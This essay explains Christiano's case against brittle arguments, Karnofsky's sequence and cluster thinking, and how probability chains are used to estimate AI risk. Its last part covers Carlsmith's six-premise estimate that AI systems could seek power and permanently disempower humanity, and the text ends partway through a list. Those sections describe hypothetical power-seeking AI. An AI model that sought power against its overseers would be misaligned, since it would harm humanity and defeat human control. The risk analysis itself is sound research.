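# Paul Christiano's "Beware brittle arguments" and the case for robust conclusions

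## What Christiano argued in 2013

"Beware brittle arguments" is a short essay by Paul Christiano, now known mainly for his work on AI safety, published on his blog on 8 May 2013. It argues that clever objections to broadly good developments, such as economic growth, are usually too weak to overturn the case for them. A brittle argument has several uncertain steps, and an error in any one of them would make its conclusion fail or reverse, while a robust conclusion would still hold if any one of the arguments for it failed. People now cite the essay for the broader advice to distrust conclusions that depend on one long chain of inference and to prefer those supported by several lines of argument. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014), gave similar advice about strange and consequential actions, for which one should "seek robustness (not just magnitude)".

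Christiano wrote the essay four years before finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him about the dangers of advanced AI. The blog, *Rational Altruist*, was subtitled "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder" and covered practical questions about doing as much good as possible: whether to give money now or save it, whether to pay for technological progress, and whether anyone can predictably influence the far future. The day before the essay on brittle arguments, in *The value of prosperity* (2013), Christiano tried to weigh the benefits of a richer world against the harm from industrial accidents, wars and natural disasters, but did not settle their relative sizes.

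### Expected value and chains of probability

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 2 with probability 0.7 has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, or 1.6. The bet is worth taking on average even though it usually loses. For the same reason, a large enough harm can count heavily against an action even if it is unlikely.

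When an argument needs several claims to be true together, the probability that they all hold is found by multiplying the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true. For two claims A and B, this is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A. A third claim C adds another factor, the probability of C given both A and B. Two claims are independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Only then can one multiply the probabilities each claim has on its own.

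Dependence between steps can make a large difference to an argument's probability. If five steps are independent and each has a probability of 80%, the probability that all five are true is 33% (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.328). Suppose instead that the first step has a probability of 80% but would, if true, make the rest much more likely, so that each later step has a probability of 95% given the ones before it. The probability that all five are true is then 65%.

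### The premises

According to its abstract, *Beware brittle arguments* (2013) begins with the observation that some trends look good in many ways. Economic growth, for example, often improves people's lives. It could also lead them to eat more meat or have more accidents, and someone might conclude from one of these effects that growth does harm on balance. Christiano gives several reasons for thinking such objections are usually weak. They tend to rely on more than one uncertain proposition. They are also based on one drawback and leave out the positive effects. Finally, good developments often make other good developments easier, so the impact of any single change is closer to the average impact than it would be if the change acted alone.

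The claim that good developments help one another is the least obvious of these, and Christiano explained something close to it a month later, in comments under a post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). Christiano reasoned that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on which things it speeds up. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as education, science and better government, but not ageing or natural disasters. Accidents, conflicts and the depletion of resources fall in between, because only some of their causes speed up with the economy. If people are mostly trying to do good things, faster growth should shift the balance towards the good, and expecting this doesn't require a detailed story about which good thing will matter most.

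The essay is narrower than the maxim people draw from it. The maxim applies to any long chain of inference, including one that ends in a huge speculative benefit. Christiano's conclusion applies only when a single line of objection is set against a trend that already has many things in its favour. Part of his case would also fail if good developments got in each other's way. Someone who thinks growth is not broadly good could accept the maxim and still reject the essay. A physicist who trusts a forty-step derivation could agree with Christiano about growth without accepting the maxim.

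### How much work a low probability does

A calculation with made-up numbers shows which premises matter most. Suppose a development is certain to bring a benefit of 1. An objector claims that it will also cause a harm through five independent steps, each with a probability of 80%, so the probability of harm is 0.328. If the harm has a size of 3, the expected value is 1 − 0.328 × 3, or about 0.02, and the benefit and expected harm roughly cancel out. If the harm has a size of 10, the expected value is −2.28, so the expected harm outweighs the benefit even though the chain is still about twice as likely to fail as to hold.

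The uncertainty of the steps discounts the harm by a factor of three, so the objection can still succeed if the harm is catastrophic. If the steps support one another and the chain holds 65% of the time, a harm of about 1.5 is enough to break even.

The complaint that the objector has left out other effects is stronger. Suppose someone looks just as hard for speculative benefits and finds one, also of size 10 and also at the end of a chain with a probability of 0.328. It cancels the speculative harm, and the expected value goes back to 1. An objector who searched only for drawbacks has therefore shown very little, however careful the arithmetic. But if a fair search finds no benefit on the same scale, the speculative harm still counts against the action.

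Numbers can also illustrate the claim that developments help one another. Suppose nine of ten developments have a direct effect of +1 and the tenth has a direct effect of −1, for an average of 0.8. If a share s of each development's impact comes through its influence on the whole group, and the rest comes from its direct effect, the bad one has a total effect of (1 − s) × (−1) + s × 0.8, which is positive once s passes 56%. If the bad one's direct effect is −5 instead, the average drops to 0.4 and s has to pass 93%. Mutual support can plausibly outweigh a modest drawback, but to outweigh a severe one it would have to account for nearly all of the development's impact, which is a strong claim to make about most changes.

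### The meat objection

Christiano's example of meat is a good test because people have tried to quantify it. The objection is that making poor people richer leads them to eat more animals, most of which suffer on farms, and that this suffering might outweigh the human gain. York and Gossard found in 2004 that each additional $1,000 of income per head in African countries goes with 1.66 kg more meat per person per year. An estimate from 2015 combined that figure with the mix of meats eaten in low-income African countries and rough guesses at how much suffering a kilogram of each involves. For one person with an extra $1,000 of income, the estimated suffering from a year's additional meat was between 0.65 and 138 days for chickens and rabbits, with a middle value of about 10. The range was 0.16 to 41 days for pigs, goats and sheep, and 0.04 to 13 days for large animals such as cattle.

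The top of each range is more than two hundred times the bottom. Much of that spread comes from a deliberate allowance for a tenfold error in either direction, which the omitted factors partly justify. African farm animals are smaller than American ones, so more of them die for the same weight of meat, and weaker rules on slaughter would increase the harm further. But some of the new meat comes from farms less intensive than American factory farms. The estimate also left out all of growth's other effects, including those on wild animals, the climate and technology.

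The main objection to the estimate was that it singled out the one effect that looks bad and left out those other routes. A richer world would have more researchers working on meat substitutes and a bigger market for any company that succeeded. This objection applies Christiano's complaint about the selection of drawbacks to his own example. The reply was that the link from income to meat consumption is better established because it is direct and strong, whereas the link from growth in a poor country to better meat substitutes runs through several further steps. A second suggestion was that development lowers birth rates and so eventually reduces the number of people eating meat. The answer was that rich countries eat about ten times as much meat per person as poor ones, which far outweighs the difference in population.

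The estimate then changed because of a misreading. It had excluded fish on the understanding that income and fish consumption were unrelated in African countries, but York and Gossard had found an increase of 0.79 kg per $1,000. A corrected calculation, with new assumptions about animal suffering, put the harm to animals from an extra $1,000 at 2 points on a welfare scale from −100 to +100. On this basis, its author took a generally agnostic view of the direct effects of growth, except for lifting people out of serious poverty, and later replaced that model too.

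The meat objection is hard to call brittle in the sense of depending on many doubtful steps. The claim that people eat more meat as they get richer is about as secure as anything in the debate, and few doubt that factory-farmed animals suffer. The uncertainty is about how much they suffer, how to compare that suffering with human welfare, and what else growth does. Christiano's point about uncertain propositions therefore applies less strongly here than his point about omitted effects, and those effects are themselves less certain than the rise in meat consumption. The example leaves the case for growth among the very poor intact, but it doesn't show that the objection was weak.

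### When one consideration should win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended an opposing attitude. He calls an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn, not merely adjust, a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. Anyone who has missed such a consideration may be working in the wrong direction, so on this view it makes sense to look for them and to change course on finding one, however many ordinary reasons supported the old plan.

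The exchange under Yudkowsky's post clearly illustrates the two attitudes. Yudkowsky suspected that faster economic growth is bad because of its effect on AI. To him, an AI that reliably keeps to good goals, which he called Friendly AI, seemed to need a long series of insights, each depending on the last. Building an AI without that assurance seemed easier to speed up by adding people and money. Faster growth would then bring dangerous AI sooner and leave fewer years to develop Friendly AI.

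Christiano broke this into five claims, thought none of them deserved a probability above one half, and put the probability that all five were true below 1%. He estimated that even if the story were true, one year with 1% higher productivity might make the future 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after discounting for the story's improbability. He guessed that the benefit of a lower risk of war alone was several orders of magnitude larger. He called reliance on one particular story about how things go wrong "a really brittle way to reason".

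Yudkowsky thought the probabilities far too low, and he also questioned the benefits. If the whole long-run future depends on what kind of AI people build, then more capital, better schools and less poverty affect that future only by affecting AI, and somebody should be able to explain how. This argument changes what the other effects are worth as well as adding a large harm, so pointing out that it ignores those effects doesn't answer it. Christiano did suggest some ways they could affect AI. A war could push people into running a less safe system, and better public discussion could help them choose a safer line of research. Yudkowsky thought the main weakness of his own argument was the chance that growth's many other good effects would outweigh the harm, rather than the number of steps in the argument. That agrees with the arithmetic above, where a comparable benefit did more to make the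 development good on balance than the low probability of the harm did.

Bostrom's position also has a difficulty that he has discussed himself. Crucial considerations can come in a series, each reversing the verdict of the one before, and someone who has just found the second has little reason to think there is no third. That is a reason to keep investigating and to be slow to act on the latest reversal, especially where acting on it would do damage that people can see now.

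### The long run

Christiano soon qualified the case for growth. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014) he considered the popular argument that contributing to progress must be very valuable because technological, economic and social progress have gone along with better lives. He accepted this for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but not for people after that. He argued that better technology improves life at the time and leads to better technology later, which fully explains the historical pattern, but that progress must eventually slow to almost nothing as it runs into physical limits. People in the distant future will live after that point whether it comes a little earlier or later. If the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred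 years sooner.

Christiano also did not think that faster progress makes humanity much safer. He argued that most threats to humanity's long-term future come from human activity, so progress brings on dangers almost as fast as it improves our ability to handle them. A commenter pointed out that natural threats, such as asteroid impacts, are an exception, and that a 0.01% annual risk adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. Christiano replied that speeding up progress by one year avoids only one year of that risk, which is 0.01% at most. He concluded that the direction of progress, meaning the order in which capabilities arrive, matters roughly ten times as much as its overall speed.

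This leaves the conclusion of the 2013 essay formally intact, since Christiano still allowed that progress might have a modest positive effect in the long run. But a smaller benefit is easier to outweigh. If the benefit in the illustrative calculation is 0.1 instead of 1, a harm of 0.3 at the end of the five-step chain is enough to cancel it out. Christiano also considered the idea that faster progress makes society function better and deal with its problems more effectively, but judged it too speculative to count as robust. That idea is similar to the 2013 premise that good developments help one another, a premise that looks much safer over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years.

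Cluelessness is philosophers' term for the worry that nobody can tell whether an action does good or harm once all its later consequences are counted. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, discussed this worry in terms of flow-through effects, an action's indirect and later consequences, and found it very hard to judge even whether these are positive or negative overall. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, restates the point most relevant to Christiano's argument, that one cannot assume the unknown effects cancel out and then decide on the well-measured ones alone.

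For growth, this means the complaint about omitted effects also applies to the people who make it. A defender who counts income, health and schooling leaves out a great deal, as does an objector who counts only meat. Christiano's reasoning works only if the effects people have noticed are a fair sample of the ones they haven't. The historical record gives some support for that over the next few decades, but there is no record of the far future to sample from, and the effects people notice first are mostly near-term. Tomasik's own response was to favour actions that seem likely to do good across many scenarios, such as building institutions from which all sides gain, or encouraging philosophical inquiry. That is also a search for robustness, though choosing the actions still requires a judgement about whether their unseen effects will tend to be good or bad.

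## Karnofsky's sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's advice to seek robustness comes from GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a post about how the charity evaluator compares very different causes. In 2014 GiveWell rated its options on several criteria and favoured those that did well on most of them, instead of combining everything into a single measure of good done. Some people found this odd in an organisation that wanted to do as much good as possible, because they thought a big enough advantage on one criterion should make up for weakness on the rest. Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, defended the practice by distinguishing two styles of reasoning. He did not claim the idea was original, and he listed Christiano's essay among several earlier pieces that overlap with it.

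### One model or several

In sequence thinking, a person makes a decision using a single model of the world. They break the decision into questions, take a best guess at each, and accept whatever conclusion the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives, see which choice each one supports, and weigh the results against each other. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a crude observation, such as that a plan resembles others that went badly.

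How much weight a verdict can carry depends on its robustness, by which Karnofsky means roughly the "odds that my view would remain stable" if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. Robustness differs from precision. A cost estimate given to three decimal places can turn out to be badly wrong when somebody points out a missing item, while the vague belief that vaccines save lives would survive almost any new study. Robustness also differs from a conclusion's ability to survive the loss of one supporting argument. An engineer's load calculation may be the only argument for a bridge design and still be very robust in Karnofsky's sense. In such cases sequence thinking and cluster thinking lead to the same decision, because the calculation is so much more reliable than any other perspective.

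Cluster thinking often comes with what Karnofsky called regression to normality, which means that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument must be to be taken seriously. One way to do this is to treat "conventional wisdom is right" as one more perspective to weigh.

### The vaccine charity and the space charity

Karnofsky imagined a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, and one that funds basic research to improve the odds of eventual space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar and then discounts the estimates. For the vaccines, the donor halves the estimate because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, then halves it again for doubts about the organisation's competence, leaving a quarter of the original.

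The donor discounts the space charity much more heavily, taking off 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and 95% because charities of that kind have a better track record. This leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1/8,000 of the original estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccine charity's.

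A gap of that size is easy to produce. Suppose the vaccine charity saves a life for $4,000 before the discounts and $16,000 after them. The space charity spends $1 million a year and raises the probability of colonisation by one in a billion, and the donor values colonisation as highly as saving 10^16 lives. The space charity then saves the equivalent of ten lives per dollar before the discounts and one life per $800 after them, which makes it twenty times better than the vaccine charity. If the donor instead values colonisation at 10^14 lives, the vaccine charity is five times better. Where the money goes therefore depends on which value the donor guesses, and nobody has good grounds for choosing between the two.

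A cluster thinker can use all the same facts, including the calculation, but counts expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation as separate verdicts instead of discounts on one big number. With made-up weights, the donor might give each of those three one point, all for the vaccine charity, and the speculative calculation one point at most. The vaccine charity then wins by at least three to one, whether the donor values colonisation at 10^16 lives or 10^30. In a similar example from Karnofsky, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

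Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried in the comments that this would let trivial considerations win. He argued that if someone can imagine an action causing a nuclear meltdown, that should outweigh reasons about rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky answered that an argument's certainty limits its weight but doesn't determine it. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and only an extremely uncertain one must carry little weight regardless of the stakes. The rule therefore allows ordinary caution about disasters, but how much it allows depends heavily on where someone draws the line between moderate and extreme uncertainty.

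### Reasons to limit an uncertain argument

One missing or misjudged step can make the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning wrong. Karnofsky's example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Hanson listed ten propositions that all had to be true, and gave nine of them a probability of 80% and one 50%, which multiply to 6.7%. He calculated that for someone earning $50,000 a year, a 5% chance of revival was worth $125,000, about the highest price for cryonics at the time, so 6.7% was enough to justify buying it. Lowering one of the 80% propositions to 50% brings the total down to 4.2%, which is not enough. If one of the 80% propositions should have been 1 in 100,000, the total would be less than one in a million.

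One of Hanson's 2009 estimates was an 80% chance that cryonics organisations would keep a customer frozen for long enough. In *Cryonics Chances* (2024) he gave a similar step 15%, because he had come to expect that a falling population would hold back innovation for centuries and make it harder for such organisations to last. The new chain had eight steps and an overall probability of 4%.

Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also give too low an estimate. When Hanson polled people online about the eight steps, the product of their median answers was about a sixtieth of the overall probability they gave when he asked for it directly. Karnofsky expected missing steps and generous guesses to make unusual actions look better than they are. That seems right for someone building a case for an action, but it isn't true of every chain of probabilities.

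Karnofsky also drew on forecasting, quoting the election forecaster Nate Silver on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "foxes", who combine many kinds of information and worry when their predictions differ radically from everyone else's. In a system that combines several models, a component whose answer differed from the others by a factor of 10^10 would more likely contain a coding error than a great discovery. But the comparison is limited because an election forecaster can use past results to learn how much to trust each model. As the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the comments, people comparing charities often have data on parts of a model but none on the final quantity, which nobody has ever been able to measure.

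A third argument concerns people who know that their judgement is impaired. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value should refuse to let any such argument outweigh the normal reasons against jumping. Discounting the result isn't enough, because the same drunken reasoning would choose the discount. Karnofsky accepted that the comparison is less apt for people who reason better than others, but thought people easily overestimate how well they reason. This is the hardest of his arguments for a sequence thinker to answer, because any fix within the model depends on the judgement that is in doubt.

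Karnofsky's last main argument concerns unforeseen consequences. He expected most of a donation's impact to come from factors that hadn't occurred to him, including flow-through effects. A list of foreseen outcomes leaves these out, but expert opinion and common-sense morality might still predict them. Experts may have absorbed reasons that an outsider hasn't thought of, and breaking ordinary moral rules often seems to have bad results that nobody foresaw. Karnofsky offered this as an impression, without data, and experts have no track record on the far future.

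### The case for more sequence thinking

Karnofsky nevertheless believed that the world needs more sequence thinking, and needs this more than cluster thinking. People can inspect and criticise a chain of explicit steps, but they often can't list all the impressions behind a cluster-style judgement. Sequence thinking also lets people reach a surprising conclusion before they adjust it towards conventional wisdom. He thought this was necessary for developing new ideas and understanding a subject deeply. Sequence thinking also corrects scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a small number of people as about a large one.

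Karnofsky's record shows the danger of too much caution. He at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, the potential gains from letting workers move between countries, and some effective altruists' views about which global catastrophes to worry about most. These ideas looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he underestimated how much research lay behind them. An outsider who judges robustness by how an argument looks can easily make the same mistake.

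He therefore recommended sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice between options. He also favoured limited bets on new ideas that were probably flawed, if the bets would help people test and improve those ideas. GiveWell was such a bet, since its founders started it expecting to be wrong about much of what they believed.

GiveWell has since moved closer to sequence thinking in practice. Its staff wrote in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that the arguments for cluster thinking "still ring true". They still considered expert opinion and track records, but the most important perspective was a cost-effectiveness estimate, expressed as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to poor households. In guidance updated in September 2026, GiveWell (2023) also describes a minimum cost-effectiveness that helps it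 decide which grants to make.

The staff were responding to critics such as Noah Haber, who had warned about the optimiser's curse. An organisation that picks the programmes with the highest noisy estimates will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by luck. Haber proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. GiveWell preferred to correct the inputs. For example, one trial had found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell cut this by 87%, to 1.3%. Applying Haber's rule as well would penalise the same uncertainty twice. The staff still wanted other perspectives because corrections like this can't reveal a benefit or harm that the model leaves out.

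### The formal model

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to express part of this mathematically. He compared two bets that each pay $100 with a probability of 50%. One depends on a fair coin. The other depends on whether a little-known business goes public, and its 50% is only a cautious guess. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky wanted the estimate for the business to carry less weight.

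In his model, a person has several ways of estimating an action's value. Estimate number i is e_i, and its uncertainty u_i is a standard deviation, a measure of how far the estimate would be likely to move if someone improved the model behind it. If the possible improved estimates follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

(e_1/u_1² + e_2/u_2² + …) / (1/u_1² + 1/u_2² + …)

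Each estimate has a weight of 1/u², the inverse of its variance, so doubling the uncertainty of an estimate divides its weight by four.

Suppose an investor's poor record suggests by itself that a typical bet loses $20, with an uncertainty of $20. The coin calculation has an uncertainty of only $1, so combining it with the record gives an estimate of $49.83. If the business calculation has an uncertainty of $60, the combined estimate is −$13. The investor should take the coin bet and refuse the business bet, even though the explicit calculation gave $50 for both.

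The same approach gives an answer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises to save an astronomical number of lives in return for a small payment. Someone unsure how improbable the promise is might put its probability at one in a million to avoid overconfidence, but with 10^50 lives promised, paying would still look overwhelmingly worthwhile. Karnofsky objected that this turns confusion about a probability into near-certainty about what to do. In his model, a very uncertain estimate barely changes the ordinary expectation that giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea. He would still pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was.

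However, the formula caps an argument's influence only if uncertainty grows with the size of the claim. If the uncertainty stays the same, raising an estimate raises the combined result in proportion. That assumption of growing uncertainty is reasonable for the mugger, whose huge number is the most doubtful part of the story, but it has to hold for each argument for the formula to give the results Karnofsky wanted.

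Karnofsky's own worked example used distributions with much more room for extreme values. Cotton-Barratt objected that Karnofsky had reported medians as if they were expected values, and Karnofsky added a disclaimer and released the averages. When he made one model much more optimistic and more uncertain, the combined median went from 961 to 896 and the average from 5,289 to 5,310. Making a model more robust raised the median to 6,569 and the average to 11,674. The averages therefore supported his main point in this example, although Cotton-Barratt showed that other distributions could behave differently.

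The choice of weights also matters in ordinary charity evaluation. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a reanalysis that combined direct and indirect evidence on how many deaths clean water prevents. Depending on the weight given to each kind of evidence, the estimated benefit can be about 50% lower or 40% higher than GiveWell's earlier figure. For one programme, the reanalysis gave the indirect evidence three quarters of the weight because it had lower variance, and the estimate fell by about 20%.

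### When two confident estimates conflict

Beckstead gave a counterexample to the formula. Two models estimate an action's value, one at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The weights are 1/100 and 1/10,000, so the combined estimate is (10 + 1) / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 1,089. Beckstead thought this was wrong, because the model with the higher estimate implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,089. He suggested averaging the estimates, weighted by the probability that each model is correct. Equal probabilities would give 5,500.

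Karnofsky thought 1,089 was reasonable because the model with the lower estimate has far less uncertainty. He suspected the result seems strange only because the two ranges hardly overlap. He also rejected the averaging method, since he meant his models as different ways of looking at the same question, rather than as rival theories of which exactly one is true.

Cotton-Barratt thought neither approach was quite right. If two models are both very confident but give radically different answers, the sensible conclusion is that one is badly wrong, and the next step is to recheck the assumptions. This is the most convincing of the three responses. The estimates are 9,000 apart, which is 90 times the larger uncertainty. Karnofsky's uncertainties are supposed to allow for missing factors, so a conflict this large is strong evidence that at least one of the uncertainties is much too small. If both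 should have been 5,000, the formula would also give 5,500, but it can't be used to work out which correction to make.

### A larger universe

Robert Wiblin, another commenter, thought the cap could make people ignore important discoveries. He imagined a donor who believes the solar system is all there is. The donor gives the space charity five out of five for its possible impact but chooses a charity that helps people now. Then scientists discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, making the universe about 10^22 times larger. The space charity's score can't go any higher, so the donor's decision stays the same.

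Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes people wrong less often, but that its mistakes fall in the cases where the most is at stake, so it might improve the typical result while lowering the average one. Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be perfectly rational and consistent with maximising expected value. He also denied that cluster thinking improves only the typical result, citing his examples of impaired judgement and of harmful means to grand ends, where following the calculation looks plainly irrational.

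The formula gives an even stranger result than Wiblin described. If the discovery multiplies both the space charity's estimated value and the uncertainty of that estimate by 10^22, the estimate's weight falls by a factor of 10^44. A well-established fact about astronomy would then weaken the case for going to space.

Karnofsky applied his scepticism to the total value of an action. He thought a donor was unlikely to find an action far better than the alternatives, however big the universe is. Someone who was instead sceptical that the charity would affect space colonisation might give that effect a tiny probability, but a larger universe would then still multiply the expected value by 10^22. Karnofsky's approach makes sense when the large number comes from the same speculation as the rest of the argument. When the number is well established and only the charity's effect is in doubt, Wiblin's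 objection is hard to answer.

### How Karnofsky differs from Christiano

Christiano's reason for doubting one kind of argument is a claim about how the world works, and it would be much weaker if good developments did not help one another. Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking would be unaffected, because it rests on how fallible human reasoning is. Cluster thinking is a general procedure for making decisions, and it limits speculative benefits as much as speculative harms. Christiano's essay gives no particular reason to reject the space charity, because the argument for that charity isn't an objection to any broadly good trend.

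Carl Shulman's comment on the GiveWell post was closer to Christiano's complaint about omitted effects. Shulman thought enormous differences between causes often arise because people explore the largest possible gains for only one of them, for example by counting future generations for one cause and not the other. A fair comparison would also include how vaccinating children might affect the long-run future. Karnofsky agreed this would narrow the gap, but thought guesses about flow-through effects could still decide the result.

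The two approaches also treat the meat objection to economic growth differently. Someone following Christiano would look for growth's other effects and ask whether they outweigh the harm to animals. A cluster thinker could give substantial weight to the well-established link between income and meat consumption, but limit the influence of any guess about how an animal's suffering compares with a person's.

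## AI risk as a chain of steps

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI systems permanently take control from humanity or destroy it. The case for it can look brittle because several uncertain claims must all be true for disaster to follow. People have split the case into two to six steps. Their estimates of the risk differ mainly because they judge the steps differently and leave out different routes to disaster.

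### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It assigns a probability to each step of the argument, assuming that the earlier steps are true. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well what they could do with more power over people and the world. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

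| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
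| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought it reasonable to add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%, though he did not publish new figures for each premise.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the total. Raising the last probability to 100% and each of the others by ten points gives about 13%, while lowering all of them by ten points gives 1.6%. The two premises at 40% matter most, because adding ten points to either one raises the total by a quarter. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly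 on his mood.

Companies are now openly trying to build systems of this kind, so the second premise looks more likely than it did in 2021. If the first two premises were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the overall probability would be 9.9%. But the other probabilities should probably change too. Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have less time to prepare, and there will be more years before then in which something can go wrong.

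Carlsmith also had two doubts that don't belong to any one premise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. Both doubts are outside-view considerations, based on similar cases and the reliability of the people involved rather than on the details of the argument. He tried to allow for them within his probabilities, as a sequence thinker would, whereas a cluster thinker would count them separately.

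### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's method would have given Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

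Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying badly judged probabilities. He accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, but he objected to the method and identified three ways it goes wrong.

One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Someone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which Trump has already passed four, and ask what that implies about the voters. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with a probability of 45%. Before the contest starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true chance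 of passing all six is 8.1%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably a strong one. After four wins, the chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to Trump's odds in the markets.

People who know the rule may still not follow it. Yudkowsky thought they adjust much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one happen.

Another error is avoiding extreme probabilities. People who have learned about overconfidence may hesitate to give any step more than 80%, even when the evidence supports 95%. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten at 95% multiply to 60%. A sceptic can therefore lower the total just by adding steps.

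The last error is treating optional stages as required. If an event can happen in several ways, the probability of one path is only a lower bound on the probability of the event. Yudkowsky did not think this error had affected Silver's forecast much, but it clearly applies to Carlsmith's. Even if nobody had a strong incentive to build an AI system, for example, researchers might build one out of curiosity, and it might seek power. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound for this reason, and later guessed that such paths made up no more than about half of the risk.

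### Is it a fallacy?

The example Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned each estimate on the earlier ones and had explained this in a footnote. He had considered other routes to revival but thought them far less likely than the main one. Before building the model, he had also chosen the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not looking for reasons to say no.

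Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. In his first version, the categories for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb what they would imply. A commenter pointed out that Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that people would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the commenter argued, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller.

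Kaufman still thought the method was good in general, and that two examples were too few to condemn it. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, by estimating the share who continue at each step. This works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final figure directly. Another commenter had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and recalled that its best forecasters used such breakdowns all the time.

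Those successes come from areas where people can check their forecasts. A business that overestimates one step soon finds out, and a tournament forecaster gets a score. Nobody has repeatedly predicted AI catastrophes and compared the predictions with the results. The evidence supports the method as a way of thinking through a problem, but it gives little reason to trust a particular figure for AI risk.

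Carlsmith discussed the fallacy in his report and defended breaking arguments down more generally. Using only a few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to be true, and some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He considered this weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

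### Five stages and a 2.6% risk

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in a review called *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, divided the case into three. In early 2026 a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided it into five, each a point at which disaster might be averted:

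- People might never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training might be enough to make them safe (70%).
- If it isn't, researchers might still solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (70%).
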